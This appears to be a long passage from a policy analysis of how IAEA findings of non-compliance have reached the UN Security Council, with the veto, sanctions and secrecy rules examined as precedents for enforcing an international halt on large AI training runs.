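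Events have so far supported him. The sanctions of 2006 to 2010 formally returned in September 2025 under a procedure in the 2015 deal, but Russia and China deny that they are in force. The day after the Board's vote, Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, said Moscow would not allow sanctions to return "under any circumstances", according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). The committee meant to oversee the sanctions had no chair.

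On 17 September the United States asked the Council to extend by a year the mandate of the panel of experts that would monitor the sanctions. The proposal won eleven votes, but Russia and China vetoed it, as The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026) reported. The two countries had also turned down eight candidates for the panel, so the veto ended its mandate before it had started work. Britain's ambassador said the sanctions still bound every UN member. The General Assembly debated the veto on 1 October, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026), but could not reverse it.

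The Council met on Iran again on 27 October. *China slams US policy on Iran as Russia rejects legality* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV, links the meeting to the Board's report. Russia and China opposed holding the meeting, but they could not veto a vote on the agenda and lost by eleven to two. The Director General, Rafael Grossi, told the Council that inspectors had been ready to return for months, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. Iran had refused them access except at the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

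Iran's ambassador to the Agency, Reza Najafi, had said in September that the strikes made safe access to the bombed facilities "materially impossible". This may well be true of some collapsed tunnels and halls, but Grossi said Iran was also withholding access to intact facilities. Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, offered to accept verification as part of a wider agreement, which suggests that Iran also hopes to trade access.

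Two months after the report, inspectors still had no access beyond Bushehr. According to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, the Agency proposed "incremental steps" toward their return in a report that AFP saw on 13 November, and said it could not conclude that Iran had not diverted declared nuclear material. That is not evidence that Iran diverted any. Bombing has set back Iran's enrichment capacity, but the Agency knows less about Iran's uranium than it did before the finding.

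### Why some reports led to action

Six reports on four countries are too few to give a meaningful success rate. They also leave out disputes settled before they reached the Council. In September 1981 the Director General told the Board that the Agency could no longer verify that nobody was diverting fuel from one reactor in India and one in Pakistan. Both governments agreed to more safeguards under political pressure, and neither case went to the Council. The Council tends to receive the cases that milder methods have failed to settle, so its poor record does not show that reporting is useless.

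A few cases can still disprove a general claim. North Korea and Syria show that a finding of non-compliance does not reliably lead to sanctions, even when the Board reports it at once. Researchers can also compare the same country at two times, which keeps at least some of its circumstances constant.

Whether a permanent member supported the reported state explains most of the differences in the Council's response. In the Board, all five permanent members sponsored the resolution on Iraq and voted to report Iran in 2006, and the Council took strong action in both cases. China opposed the finding on North Korea in 1993, and Russia and China both opposed the reports on Syria and on Iran in 2026. In those three cases the Council went no further than requests. The exception is North Korea in 2003, when China voted with the Board's majority but the Council still did nothing. A vote to report commits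 a government to very little, so it can vote to report a state it supports and still resist sanctions.

The two Iranian cases are the most useful comparison. Russia and China supported sanctions in 2006 but blocked even a monitoring panel twenty years later. A major reason was Russia's break with the West over Ukraine, where, as Britain's ambassador told the Council, Russia has used Iranian-designed drones. But Israel and the United States, two of the states demanding access, had also attacked Iran, which gave Russia and China an argument against pressure that they lacked in 2006. The comparison shows that a patron's position can change, but not how much of this change came from the alliance with Iran and how much from the attacks.

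A country's ability to retaliate also matters. North Korea could threaten Seoul with artillery even before it had nuclear weapons, so the United States and South Korea had strong reasons to avoid a confrontation. Iraq, by contrast, had few ways left to retaliate in 1991.

Better evidence seems to have made less difference to whether the Council acted than one might expect. The samples and satellite images from North Korea in 1993 were stronger evidence than inspectors had about a building in Syria that no longer existed, yet neither case led to sanctions at the time. Nobody now disputes that inspectors are shut out of most Iranian sites. The best counterexample is North Korea's nuclear test, after which China voted for sanctions within five days. But the test also made North Korea more dangerous and embarrassed China, so better proof was not the only change.

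Defeat in war best explains why Iraq was disarmed so thoroughly. Iraq had accepted the Council's ceasefire terms, which gave inspectors much wider powers than its safeguards agreement did. Military damage alone does not have this effect. Iran was also heavily bombed, but the Council had not authorized the attacks and imposed no terms afterward, and inspectors lost access.

Findlay sees another trend in the Board's own votes. Support for its findings fell from 31 votes on Iraq to 28 on North Korea, 22 on Iran and 17 on Syria, which he takes as strong evidence that the Board had become more politicized. The 2025 vote on Iran, with 19 in favor, was near the lower end of that range. But his comparison leaves out the 2003 vote on North Korea, which had 31 in favor and none against, so differences between the countries may explain the results as much as the passage of time does.

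A halt agency should assume that the Council will act quickly only when no permanent member wants to protect the accused state. More precise measurements would probably not have persuaded China in 1993 or Russia in 2026. The agency should still collect good evidence, because even willing governments may hesitate without it.

### A banned training run beside these delays

A training run would need roughly 29,000 H100 chip-days to reach the proposed limit of 10^24 FLOP, meaning 29,000 chips running for one day or any equivalent combination. This assumes that each chip runs at 40 percent of its peak speed of 990 × 10^12 FLOP per second, and so completes about 3.4 × 10^19 FLOP per day.

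The last three columns of the next table show how much computation clusters of different sizes could complete during three delays, as a multiple of the 10^24 limit. The delays are the five days an accused state has to respond under the MIRI draft, the 28 days the Council took to respond to the finding on Iraq, and the 455 days between the first finding on Iran and sanctions.

| H100 chips | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | In 5 days | In 28 days | In 455 days |
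|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 3 days | 1.7 | 9.6 | 156 |
| 1,000 | About 29 days | 0.17 | 0.96 | 16 |
| 16 | About 5 years | 0.003 | 0.015 | 0.25 |

With 10,000 chips, a developer could finish the run before the accused state's five days ended. With 1,000 chips, even a response as fast as the Council's response to Iraq would come just before the end of the run, and only if the governing council found the violation on the first day. Resolution 707 also stopped nothing by itself, since inspectors still had to find and dismantle the equipment.

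The Council would have time to act on a run that used 16 chips, but a cluster this small fits into two ordinary servers and falls outside the draft's monitoring. The agency would have to learn about the run from a whistleblower or an intelligence service.

Someone would therefore have to stop a fast run before any report reaches the Council. In a declared facility, the halt agency's own staff could do it. The website for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a draft treaty titled *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The draft provides for continuous on-site monitoring and lets the agency order a developer to pause a run. If the agency cannot verify what the chips are doing, the operator must turn them off. The agency could then report the case to the Council with the chips already idle.

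An undeclared facility would be harder to stop in time. Under the same draft, a majority of the agency's executive council can approve a challenge inspection, and the state must then admit inspectors within 24 hours. In that time, 10,000 chips would complete about a third of a banned run. Inspectors could still arrive before the end if someone reported the run on its first day and the council voted immediately. If the run used 1,000 chips, inspectors would have several weeks. In either case, the timetable works only if the state admits the inspectors, and North Korea, Syria and Iran all refused inspectors access to important sites.

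If the state refuses, other governments must normally try sanctions or appeal to the Security Council before they attack the facility, but the draft waives these steps in time-sensitive situations. A run on 10,000 chips is always time-sensitive, so in the most serious cases governments might always use this exception and never go to the Council.

Sanctions would also have less effect on a training run than on enrichment. Iran needed a steady supply of parts to expand its centrifuge plants, so a trade ban could slow the expansion. A developer that already has its chips, data and electricity needs almost nothing from abroad to finish a run, though sanctions could still keep it from getting more chips for the next run.

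After a training run ends, the Council could order the state to surrender the chips, admit inspectors and delete the model. Nobody could be sure that the state had deleted every copy, because a trained model is a set of files that may fit on one portable drive. Uranium can also go missing, as it has in Iran, but it can't be copied. Taking away the chips would still help, because using a model on a large scale and training a stronger one both require many chips.

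A single completed run at the limit would not necessarily be a disaster, since developers have already trained larger models. A state trying to build superintelligence might need far larger runs, which would give other governments more time. The same 10,000 chips would need about 290 days for a run of 10^26 FLOP. That is still less than the 310 days the Council took, after the Board's finding in Iran's first case, to make its demands mandatory.

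## The Security Council's powers and the veto

A treaty binds only the states that join it, so a country that stayed out of an AI halt treaty would have no duty under it to stop training. The Security Council can impose that duty. Under Article 25 of the UN Charter, all 193 member states agree to carry out the Council's decisions, and under Article 103 their Charter obligations prevail over those in any other treaty. The Council has often acted slowly or not at all on the IAEA's reports, but no agency could give itself the power to bind states that haven't joined its treaty.

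Before it uses Chapter VII, the Council must determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression.

### Rules for states outside the treaty

The closest precedent for a worldwide rule is UN Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004), in which the Council declared that the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons threatens international peace. According to a briefing from Chatham House, a British research institute, this finding allowed the Council to set binding rules under Chapter VII. Every state must refuse to help non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, obtain these weapons, and must outlaw attempts to obtain them. It must also control the materials that go into them through accounting, physical protection, border checks and export controls. The rules bind India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT. Pakistan, then on the Council,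 voted for them.

Only the first three paragraphs of the resolution contain enforceable duties for states, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research organization. It adds that some distrust remained even after the Council had addressed many of the concerns about the draft. A committee of the Council's members reviews what states have done, but the resolution gives it no power to inspect anything. The committee's mandate runs until 30 November 2032, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

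An AI version of Resolution 1540 could require every state to outlaw training runs above the threshold, account for its chips and control their export. Taiwan is not a UN member, but the resolution would bind the countries that supply its chip plants. The drafters would have to change Resolution 1540's definition of a non-state actor, which covers only people and entities that are not acting under a state's lawful authority. With that wording, a government could exempt a company from the ban by licensing its training run.

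A Council resolution on the AI halt should copy paragraph 5 of Resolution 1540, in which the Council said that the resolution does not alter the IAEA's responsibilities or the rights and obligations of the NPT's parties. Without such a clause, states would have to follow the Council's rules wherever those rules conflicted with the halt treaty.

The Council can also give orders to a single government. In October 2006 it ordered North Korea to give up its nuclear weapons and act in accordance with the NPT, which North Korea said it had left. The Council could therefore legally bind a state that withdrew from the halt treaty to keep obeying the treaty's limits. North Korea refused to comply, so a legal duty may not be enough.

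### What Article IX adds

The Council has no nuclear inspectors of its own, but Article IX of the relationship agreement obliges the Agency to give it, at its request, the information and assistance it needs to maintain or restore peace. The Council can order a state to admit inspectors and ask the Agency to send them, much as it did in Iraq in 1991. It can also give the inspectors wider rights than the state has accepted, which the Agency's Board cannot do, as Goldschmidt points out in *Safeguards Noncompliance*.

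The American proposals of March 1956 went further. In the United Nations copy, the Agency was to "have due regard" to its members' obligations under Article 48, paragraph 2, of the Charter. That paragraph requires UN members to carry out the Council's decisions directly and through the international agencies they belong to. The World Bank's and the International Monetary Fund's 1947 agreements with the United Nations contain similar language.

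The final Article IX leaves out Article 48 and keeps only the duty to provide the Council with information and assistance, adding the words "at its request". The omission makes little difference to governments, whose duty to carry out the Council's decisions comes from the Charter. If the Council banned nuclear trade with a country, governments would still have to use their votes on the Board to stop the Agency from helping that country. But the Agency has no explicit duty to take the ban into account.

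A halt agency's drafters could restore a narrow form of the American clause that forbids the agency to approve a training run or chip shipment the Council has prohibited. This would prevent the agency's staff from undermining sanctions, but would not give the Council control over ordinary inspections.

### The objection from the veto

The case against relying on the Council has four premises:

1. The agency can find a violation but cannot force a state to end it.
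2. Only the Council can order sanctions that bind every UN member or authorize force against a violator.
3. Any permanent member can veto such a decision.
4. The United States and China lead the world in AI, and both are permanent members.

If all four are true, the Council cannot act against either of the two states best able to break the halt.

The Charter offers no way around the third premise. A state that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI, but this rule does not apply under Chapter VII, so an accused permanent member can veto sanctions against itself. Often it does not need to vote, because other governments anticipate the veto. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the Board's latest referral of Iran was seen as largely symbolic because Russia and China could block sanctions.

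Governments can refuse to export chips without asking the United Nations, and Article 51 of the Charter lets them defend themselves against an armed attack. They need the Security Council to bind reluctant third countries and to make most other uses of force lawful. A halt treaty could not authorize such force against a state that had not joined it, because the Charter's ban on force would prevail over the treaty.

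Whether the first premise holds depends on how much an agency controls. The IAEA has little that a determined violator needs, but an agency that could cut off the supply of chips would have more influence.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States tried to remove the veto from nuclear enforcement in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. That March, two groups led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would own and run all dangerous atomic plants. Their report did not discuss punishment because the groups did not want to suggest mistrust of the Soviet Union, according to OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office.

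The technical advisers instead expected the authority to work as a warning device, according to Wu (1972) in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress. A government that seized the authority's plants would need about a year to make enough bombs to be a serious threat. In that time, the other members could go to war against it with conventional weapons.

Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Truman chose to present the plan, expected three months to a year of warning and thought that was not enough. He insisted on penalties, though the Acheson and Lilienthal groups unanimously opposed them. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed punishments for five offenses, including illegal possession of a bomb and interference with the authority's work. He said, "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements".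 He feared that with a veto, the Council might still be debating when the violator finished its bomb.

Baruch's argument about time is much stronger for AI. He was worried about a period of 12 months, whereas a cluster of 10,000 H100 chips could reach the proposed training limit in about three days.

The proposal also reversed American policy. Wu recounts that the United States had strongly supported the veto when governments negotiated the UN Charter, because it would not let other countries send its forces into an unknown future war. Baruch's delegation replied that the exception would cover only atomic energy and that states would accept it freely. It also suggested defining "armed attack" in the new treaty to include some preparations for an atomic attack, so that states could respond in self-defense. A halt treaty's drafters might want to include forbidden training runs in the definition,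 but a state outside the treaty would have no reason to accept it.

Delegates applauded Baruch's speech but privately called the veto clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, said in July that his government could not accept weakening the rule that the permanent members must agree. Moscow had few supporters in the United Nations and would usually have lost a majority vote.

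According to a cable from the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), Australia's foreign minister, Evatt, thought the atomic agency could not be under the Security Council's jurisdiction, even though its work would affect security. In 1947 the Soviet Union offered to let the control body take some decisions on inspection by majority vote, but only in what it called "appropriate cases". The Americans did not pursue the offer. Wu cites Bechhoefer's view that it could have shifted the argument from the veto to the powers of the control body, a much less sensitive subject.

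At the end of December 1946, the UN Atomic Energy Commission recommended a treaty that would ban any veto protecting a willful violator, according to a press report in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. Ten members voted for the commission's report, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it. The Council asked for another report instead of adopting the plan.

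The veto clause was probably not the main reason the plan failed. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* notes that Stalin had started a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945. Gromyko said decades later that Stalin would not have given it up. The United States would not say exactly when it would destroy its own bombs. But the clause did harm the negotiations. In Bechhoefer's view, it let Moscow oppose the plan over the veto without arguing about the merits of the controls.

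Another objection, raised in Time's *The Inflexibles* in 1946, was that a state willing to break the treaty would probably refuse its punishment too. Without a veto, the Council could have condemned the Soviet Union, but other countries would still have had to go to war to enforce the decision.

A halt treaty could include a promise by the United States and China not to veto action against violations. This would not require amending the Charter, because a state may choose not to use its veto. The promise would make a veto politically more damaging for the state that cast it, but the veto would probably still block the Council, since the Charter's voting rule makes no exception for such promises.

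### Voluntary safeguards for the permanent members

The nuclear system has mostly avoided this problem by requiring little of the states that hold a veto. The five nuclear-weapon states that the NPT recognizes are also the five permanent members. The treaty does not require them to accept safeguards, but they have made voluntary agreements with the Agency. Each government offers a list of civilian plants, and the Agency chooses which to inspect. The government can later take a plant off the list.

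A secret weapons plant in one of the Council's permanent members would not breach that country's agreement, because the NPT lets it have nuclear weapons. The Board could therefore report very little about these countries under Article XII.C of the Statute. All six of its main reports of non-compliance concerned countries without a veto. The Agency's record so far shows how the Council responds when a permanent member protects another state, but hardly anything about how it would respond to a breach by a permanent member.

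An AI halt could not copy this arrangement. If either the United States or China could take a data center off the list, the other would have no assurance that training there had stopped. The voluntary agreements are still a useful precedent because they show that permanent members can admit international inspectors to sensitive civilian plants. But a halt agency would need access to every large cluster, including military ones.

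### Zaporizhzhia

On 4 March 2022, Russian troops captured Europe's largest nuclear power plant, the six-reactor Zaporizhzhia plant in southeastern Ukraine. Ukraine's safeguards agreement covers the plant's nuclear material, but Russia controls the site. This is the clearest case in which the party the Agency has had to deal with is a permanent member of the Security Council.

In September 2022 the IAEA's Board called on Russia to end its actions at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. Twenty-six members voted for the resolution, Russia and China voted against, and seven abstained. Director General Rafael Grossi briefed the Security Council several times, and in May 2023 he presented five principles for protecting the plant, including that nobody should attack it or use it to store heavy weapons. The Council did not adopt the principles in a resolution, which Russia could have vetoed. In July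 2024 the General Assembly voted 99 to 9, with 60 abstentions, to demand that Russia withdraw its personnel from the plant, but Russia did not withdraw them.

The Agency achieved more by negotiating. Grossi led a team across the front line to the plant on 1 September 2022, and some members stayed. Later teams replaced them, so the Agency could keep checking the plant's safety and nuclear material. Their access depended on Russia. In the summer of 2023, for example, they waited about a month before they could check the roofs of two reactors for explosives.

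The dispute concerns military occupation and nuclear safety, and the Board has not treated it as non-compliance, so it is an imperfect test of what would happen if a permanent member broke an AI halt. It does show that an autonomous agency can criticize a permanent member and still keep staff at a site that member controls.

Inspectors would be less useful at a data center. At Zaporizhzhia, they have mainly helped prevent an accident at a plant whose reactors stopped supplying the grid in September 2022. If a state refused to stop a training run, inspectors could only watch it continue. A halt agency would need a way to stop the chips without the host government's cooperation during a crisis. It would have to install this before a dispute began, because a government in violation would have no reason to allow it afterward.

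### Penalties without the Council

The veto does not apply to the IAEA's own penalties. Article XII.C of the Statute lets the Board stop assistance provided by the Agency or "by a member", so the Board can also direct governments to stop supplying a project. Suspending a member's rights is harder because it requires persistent violations and a two-thirds majority, which opponents of South Africa and Israel never got.

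The Statute's drafters expected the Agency to become a major supplier of nuclear material, so that losing its assistance would hurt a country's nuclear program. Governments mostly bought fuel and reactors from each other instead, and losing most of the Agency's help did not restrain North Korea in 1994.

An AI agency could have more leverage than the IAEA, because most countries depend on NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML for advanced chips. If its treaty had a clause like Article XII.C that covered all trade in chips and chipmaking equipment, its governing council could direct members to cut off a violator without a vote at the United Nations. The penalty would be severe for most countries, but less so for China, which makes some of its own AI chips. Even the United States depends on Taiwanese factories and Dutch machines, though it could put great pressure on both suppliers to keep supplying it.

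A supply ban, like UN sanctions, would affect later training runs more than one already under way. The IAEA Statute lets members leave by giving written notice, so the treaty should keep the ban in force even if the violator withdraws.

### Goldschmidt's standing resolution

Goldschmidt wants the Council to agree on its response before it knows who the violator will be. Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Containing Crises in the Nuclear Non-Pro Regime* (2006) announced an early version, in which a binding resolution would automatically authorize three steps after a finding of non-compliance. In the later version, each step requires a resolution under Chapter VII:

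1. If the state does not cooperate and the Agency asks for help, the Council orders the state to grant wider access.
2. If the Director General cannot report full cooperation within 60 days, the Council orders the state to suspend uranium enrichment and plutonium separation.
3. If the state still refuses, the Council calls on all countries to suspend military cooperation with it.

Goldschmidt thinks governments could agree on this more easily than on a response to an actual crisis, because they would not know which states it might affect. He also hopes violators would no longer count on a veto from a friendly permanent member.

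In the later version, Goldschmidt writes that the Council would "automatically" adopt the resolutions, but each would still require a vote, and a permanent member could break its earlier commitment. To prevent this, the orders would have to take effect without a vote once the Agency reported a violation.

Christopher Ford, a former American official who attended the Board's meetings on Iran, discusses such a mechanism in *The Promise and Problems of Security Council "Automaticity"* (2009). He found no convincing legal reason why the Council could not create one. He worried mainly that the real decision would move to the Agency's Board, which he thought had become badly politicized over Iran. Normally all five permanent members must accept a measure before the Council can take it, but under an automatic system all five would have to agree to stop it. Ford doubted that Russia and China would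 ever accept this.

Ford was even more skeptical of a plan by Bennett Ramberg, another former official. Ramberg proposed a demand in the first week after a violator missed its deadline, a suspension of trade in the third, a halt to air travel in the fifth, a blockade in the seventh and military action in the ninth. Ford thought a modest resolution, limited mainly to stronger inspection rights, had the best chance.

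Ford also pointed out that a state caught with a secret plant could satisfy inspectors by opening that plant while keeping its larger ambitions. An automatic system might therefore reward a superficial remedy. The problem would be worse with AI, because a developer could open its data center after finishing training and keep a copy of the model elsewhere.

Goldschmidt's hope that governments would agree because they could not predict who the violator would be applies poorly to AI, since the United States and China know they are the most likely targets. His timetable is also too slow, because 60 days is enough for 10,000 H100s to perform about 20 times the computation the proposed limit allows. An AI version would have to order an immediate shutdown and let inspectors establish the details afterward.

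### The reversed veto on Iran

The Council has once adopted something close to an automatic penalty. Resolution 2231 of July 2015 endorsed the nuclear deal with Iran and lifted the earlier UN sanctions, but any participant in the deal could start a procedure to bring them back by notifying the Council of "significant non-performance". The sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council adopted a resolution to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore use its veto to restore sanctions but not to prevent their return.

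The United States tried to use this procedure in August 2020. It had left the deal two years earlier, and 13 of the other 14 members of the Council did not accept that it was still a participant, so the attempt failed. Britain, France and Germany had a stronger claim when they gave notice on 28 August 2025. On 19 September, four members voted to keep the sanctions suspended, nine voted against and two abstained. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed by the same margin a week later, and the sanctions returned on 27 September.

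Neither proposal came near the nine votes it needed, so the Western members' vetoes were not decisive. The sanctions' return by default mattered more, because under the usual procedure Russia or China could have vetoed a resolution to restore them.

Russia and China reject the result, arguing that the three European governments' notice was invalid because those governments had broken the deal themselves and had not followed its procedure for settling disputes. They then used the ordinary rules to obstruct enforcement, up to the September 2026 veto that ended the expert panel's mandate. Resolution 2231 brought back the legal ban but could not make governments enforce it.

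An AI resolution should therefore make the monitoring arrangements automatic too. It could name the agency as the monitor, give it a secure budget and let it send its reports to every government without approval from a Council committee. It should also list the states that can start the procedure and specify what happens if one of them leaves the treaty. Even with these changes, a 30-day wait would be much too long for a large cluster.

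Russia and China accepted the 2015 procedure as part of a deal that lifted sanctions, and the procedure applied to Iran, not to them. The United States and China would have to accept an AI version that could apply to them. They might if each feared the other's cheating more than it valued its own freedom to cheat.

### Going to the General Assembly

When a veto blocks the Council, governments can turn to the General Assembly under the Uniting for Peace resolution of November 1950. The resolution allows the Assembly to meet in an emergency session within 24 hours and recommend collective measures, including force if there has been a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Any nine members of the Council can call for the session, and no permanent member can veto the request.

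In May 1951, during the Korean War, the General Assembly recommended an embargo on shipments of arms, oil and atomic energy materials to North Korea and the People's Republic of China. After Britain and France vetoed action over their attack on Egypt in 1956, the Assembly called for a ceasefire and created a peacekeeping force. The two countries withdrew, though American financial pressure on Britain probably mattered more than the Assembly's call. In March 2022 the Assembly demanded, by 141 votes to 5 with 35 abstentions, that Russia leave Ukraine, but Russia ignored the demand.

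The Assembly's success depends on what powerful countries are willing to do. It could recommend a chip embargo against a state that broke the halt. A recommendation would help governments justify an embargo and might persuade some undecided ones, but the main suppliers can already restrict exports without it. The relationship agreement makes it easier to seek a recommendation, because the Assembly would already have the Agency's report of non-compliance.

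### If both powers want the halt

The best reply to the objection is that a halt would begin only if the United States and China both wanted it. If either later decided to build superintelligence openly, removing the veto would not save the halt, because no UN vote could force a nuclear-armed great power to stop. As long as both wanted the halt, they would have good reason to act together against anyone else who broke it. On this view, the veto would matter only when one of them wanted to protect a client state.

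This reply is largely right about open defection, since an agency with no tie to the United Nations could not compel Washington or Beijing either. The veto is therefore a weak argument against the tie, though a strong one against any treaty that lets its members act only through the Council.

The reply is less convincing for client states. China opposed a nuclear-armed North Korea but also resisted sanctions in 1993 because it did not want a crisis on its border. It could make a similar choice if a friendly government broke an AI halt. Russia, Britain and France also have vetoes. Russia has less to lose than the United States or China from a dispute over AI and might trade its vote for concessions elsewhere. A halt might have to last for decades, and Russia's position could change in that time, as it did on Iran between 2006 and 2026.

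The reply also leaves out secret violations. A government could publicly support the halt while allowing a hidden training run, then use its veto to delay an investigation until the run was finished.

The United States and China could reduce these dangers by going to the Council when the halt treaty is signed, while both still support it. They could propose a permanent resolution under Chapter VII that applied the treaty's limits to every UN member and banned chip exports to any state that refused inspection. Russia, Britain and France would each have to vote for it or abstain. The limits would then apply without a new vote, and either the United States or China could veto an attempt to repeal them.

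## Secret information

Members of the Security Council will usually want evidence before they act on a report, but the Agency receives much of its evidence in confidence. Article II of the relationship agreement lets the United Nations or the Agency withhold information if passing it on would, "in its judgement", betray the confidence of whoever supplied it. But this right is "subject to the provisions of Article IX", under which the Agency gives the Council the information the Council requires to maintain or restore peace.

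### Who decides what the Council requires

On 29 May 1957 Bernardes of Brazil asked the advisory committee to link the two articles by adding the reference to Article IX, in order to clarify the text. The United Nations minutes record that the committee agreed, and show no sign of a debate. The change also had a substantive effect, because without it the Agency could have used Article II to refuse any request under the agreement, including one from the Council.

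Neither article specifies who decides what the Council requires, but the wording favors the Council. Unlike Article II, Article IX does not refer to the Agency's own judgment. At the same meeting Bernardes had the committee tie Article IX to what the Council needs "in the exercise of its responsibility", which the Council is best placed to know. In the text the IAEA published, Article X has the Agency agree to inform the International Court of Justice subject to the Agency's own arrangements for protecting secrets, but Article IX has no such reservation.

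The Agency still has some protection. Only the Council as a whole can make a request, so a single government cannot use Article IX to demand a rival's secrets. A permanent member could probably also veto a request for data about itself.

Article II applies to reports of non-compliance too, so the Agency may leave confidential details out of them unless the Council asks for those details under Article IX.

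### The staff's duty of secrecy

Article VII.F of the Statute forbids the Director General and the staff to disclose "any industrial secret or other confidential information" that they learn through their work. This duty is subject to their responsibilities to the Agency, so inspectors can report to their superiors and the Director General can inform the Board.

Safeguards agreements also require the Agency to take "every precaution" to protect the inspected state's secrets. The Agency may give specific information only to the Board and to staff who need it. A state can also have inspectors read especially sensitive design information on its own premises, so that no copy leaves the country. US rules allow for this. When a company asks the Nuclear Regulatory Commission not to physically send information to the Agency, the Commission considers the Agency's duty of secrecy.

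The Agency can dismiss an employee who leaks secrets, but it has no criminal court, and a national court would normally need the Agency to waive the employee's immunity for official acts. Scher and colleagues therefore overstate the deterrent when they write that Agency staff face criminal penalties for leaks. Article VII.F also does not cover the diplomats who represent governments on the Board, although they read many of the same reports.

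### Inspectors in Iraq and their governments

In Iraq after 1991, the Agency acted on the Security Council's behalf under resolution 687 and reported its findings to the Council. Iraq could not object to the Agency sharing Iraqi nuclear secrets with the Council, since the Council had ordered the inspections.

The Council created a separate commission, UNSCOM, in 1991 to disarm Iraq of its chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. UNSCOM depended on governments for staff, equipment and intelligence. Early in 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence services had used its teams to place eavesdropping equipment in Iraq and listen to the Iraqi military, partly without UNSCOM's knowledge. American officials said their intelligence support was meant to help the inspections, but the reports made Iraq's long-standing complaint that the inspectors were spies more credible.

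UNSCOM left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and never returned. A year later the Council replaced it with UNMOVIC, whose inspectors were UN employees instead of staff on loan from governments. The Agency's inspectors left at the same time as UNSCOM, but Iraq's safeguards agreement remained in force, so the Agency could go back periodically to check the uranium stored there, as it reported to the Council in its *Preliminary Analysis of the Nuclear-Related "Currently Accurate, Full and Complete Declaration"*.

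A clause like Article II would not have prevented the misuse of UNSCOM, because some of UNSCOM's people and equipment also served a government, which did not have to ask for the data. The MIRI draft openly gives national governments a role. Inspectors representing the United States and China must both approve any training run above 10^22 FLOP, and the two countries also supply the auditors who work inside high-risk organizations. This would reassure the United States and China, but India or France might not want American and Chinese officials in its data centers. In the draft published with If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, the agency's own staff would do this work.

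### Iraq's declaration of December 2002

The best test of how the Agency shares dangerous information with the Council came after resolution 1441 ordered Iraq to declare all its weapons programs. Iraq handed over 11,807 pages on 7 December 2002, about 2,100 of them on nuclear matters, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Few to See Full Iraqi Report*. Several Council members, including the United States, pressed the Agency's Director General, ElBaradei, for copies of the nuclear part. He resisted because he feared a leak could help other countries build a bomb.

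The Agency gave the Council an edited version that left out details of weapons technology, descriptions of Iraq's attempts to develop sensitive equipment, and anything that could serve as a "shopping list" or a guide to suppliers. Blix, who by then headed UNMOVIC, told reporters that the inspectors were looking for "cook books", and the news agency IPS reported that they would keep the removed passages in confidential files.

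However, the five permanent members got the full text another way. The Council had agreed to give all fifteen members the declaration at the same time, after the inspectors had screened it. On 8 December American representatives instead took the Council's only complete copy to Washington, according to MEED's *Ignoring UN protests, US takes control of Iraqi dossier* (2002). They made copies for the other four permanent members. The Council's presidency justified this by saying that the full text should go to members with the expertise to judge the proliferation risk, UN News' *Security Council decides to release Iraqi arms declaration to some members* (2002) reported.

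Kofi Annan, the Secretary-General, at first said he had "no problem" with the decision to show the Security Council's ten elected members only a censored version of Iraq's weapons declaration. Two days later he called the American handling of the document "unfortunate". Syria was one of the ten, and the Southeast Missourian described anger at the decision. UN News' *Edited version of Iraq's weapons declaration prepared for all Security Council members* (2002) reported that the elected members' copies were ready on 17 December, nine days after the full text had reached New York.

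The editing also made the evidence less convincing. A diplomat who had seen the edited version told Dawn that its gaps seemed to come from the inspectors and the permanent members, not from Iraq. Readers could also still make out the names of some German and Swiss companies under the black ink.

The Agency removed passages from the nuclear part of Iraq's declaration because the knowledge in them was dangerous. Article II does not explain why it could do so. That article protects information given in confidence, but Iraq had prepared the declaration for the Council, so giving the Council the full text would not have betrayed Iraq's confidence. The Council accepted the edits, which left open whether Article IX entitled its elected members to the full text. A halt agency's agreement should therefore make danger a separate reason for withholding information.

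### Leaks and Iran's complaints

Governments and journalists often learn the Agency's secrets without using the relationship agreement. Space War's *Iran denounces 'political pressure' from UN nuclear watchdog*, an AFP story from June 2026, quoted a "confidential report" by the Agency on its lack of access to Iranian sites. Iran has threatened to go to court over such a leak, according to the headline of Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Vows Legal Action over IAEA Confidential Report Leak*. The person responsible would be hard to find, since the Agency's staff and dozens of delegations may have had the same document.

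After the Israeli strikes of June 2025, Iran made its most serious charge against the Agency, that it had divulged information that made the strikes possible (Fair Observer, *Iran Demands IAEA to Answer for Its Alleged Security Blunder*, 2025). An Iranian outlet had already published documents that it said came from Israel, as evidence that Grossi was cooperating with the Israelis. One was an Israeli request to meet him when he chaired a group of nuclear supplier countries. Such a meeting would have been ordinary diplomacy, and JNS's *Iranian outlet publishes first batch of documents allegedly stolen from Israel*, an article from an Israeli newspaper, found no concrete evidence in the documents.

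Four days before the attack, Grossi had accused Iran of secretly obtaining and analyzing the Agency's confidential documents some years earlier. The Agency claimed to have "conclusive evidence", according to Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025). If he was right, the Agency had failed to protect its files from at least one government. But his accusation does not answer Iran's charge that the Agency had helped Israel.

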